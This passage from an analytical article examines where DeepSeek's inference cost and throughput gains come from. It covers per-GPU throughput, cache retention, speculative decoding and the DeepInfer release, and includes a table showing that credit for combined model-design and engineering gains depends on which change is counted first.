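Throughput is a better basis for comparison with 2025. Zephyr cites DeepSeek's peak of 80,000 input tokens a second per GPU and says the real service reaches about 80% of its benchmarks, which would be 64,000. In 2025, H800s processed about 4,000 each, not counting tokens from stored caches. Of this 16-fold gain, a factor of 4.6 matches the fall in active parameters from 37 billion to 8 billion. A B200 performs eight-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H800. That leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for software, four-bit arithmetic, sparse attention and differences in how the two figures were measured. This calculation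 covers only prefill, where arithmetic limits the speed, and omits software's role in letting the chips work near their limits.

Other savings come from keeping caches for longer. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek stores agents' caches for three days and chatbot users' caches for seven, in a file system that holds about 100 pebibytes. That is enough to cache about 126 trillion tokens at 890 bytes per token, compared with only 0.3 trillion at V1's 389 KB.

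Improvements to software that is already good are much smaller. DeepSeek's draft model proposes five tokens at a time, and a new component predicts which of them the large model will accept, so the large model checks only those. 卜 reports a 6% gain in throughput.

Few companies can repeat DeepSeek's results by downloading DeepInfer. It supports only V4.1-Flash and, among Nvidia's chips, only the Blackwell generation. DeepSeek did not release its software for managing caches and balancing load, which it says depends too closely on its internal systems. Riley adds that the smallest deployment DeepSeek considers efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. At $7.80 per GPU per hour, they would cost about $1,000 an hour, even with too few users to fill the batches.

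### Can the credit be divided?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, the software and the chip together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that doubling efficiency at each of these three levels can yield a hundredfold gain instead of the expected eightfold. His main example is DeepSeek, which he says shaped V3's experts for Hopper chips and V4's for Blackwell and Huawei chips. He considers Google's TPUs excellent but says they run DeepSeek's models badly. He doubts that anyone can separate the three levels' contributions to the gains.

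Tri Dao, who developed FlashAttention, similarly credits memory optimisation, sparsity (as in mixture of experts) and co-design for a hundredfold fall in inference costs since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Patel gives no worked example of his hundredfold gain, but the batch-size table above contains one. The dense model costs $1.74 per million tokens at a batch of 64 requests. Switching to a mixture-of-experts model alone cuts that cost by a factor of 1.15, and raising the batch size alone to 5,400, as expert parallelism allows, cuts it by a factor of 4.7. Making both changes cuts it by a factor of 84, compared with 5.4 if their effects were independent.

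The credit each one gets depends entirely on which comes first:

| | Experts added first | Large batch added first |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (model design) | 1.15×, or 3% | 18×, or 65% |
| Batch of 5,400 instead of 64 (engineering) | 74×, or 97% | 4.7×, or 35% |

Both columns describe the same two systems and the same total saving. Averaging them gives model design 34% and engineering 66%, but that split is a convention, not a measurement. Part of the engineering share also belongs to neither engineering nor model design, because only a service with enough users can fill such a batch.

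Combined gains can also be smaller than the product of the separate gains, as with continuous batching and paged memory. In the same interview, Patel himself treats the levels as partly separable, saying that the model has contributed more than either software or hardware over the past three years.

A comparison that changes only one factor avoids the problem of order. V3.2 provides such a comparison for sparse attention, and SGLang's test provides one for expert parallelism. After V4's release, others could make one for serving software, since the model stayed the same. An article also titled *DeepSeek-V4* cites SemiAnalysis for a 1.7-fold gain in throughput per megawatt on B200s between the release and 5 June. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days on AMD's chips, but the first software ran so badly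 there that the factor reflects repairs more than progress.

vLLM reports that one host served V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, over four times as fast as most others. But even when the model is the same, a higher speed per user does not mean a lower cost per token.

Each result from changing the model or the serving system alone also applies only to the setup where it was measured. SGLang's fivefold gain from expert parallelism applies to a model with 256 experts and a small cache, and a dense model would have gained much less. Measuring how much the two kinds of change add to each other requires running both the old and the new model on both the old and the new serving system. Nobody has published all four measurements for DeepSeek's models. DeepInfer cannot supply the missing ones, because it runs neither V3 nor any model on Hopper chips.
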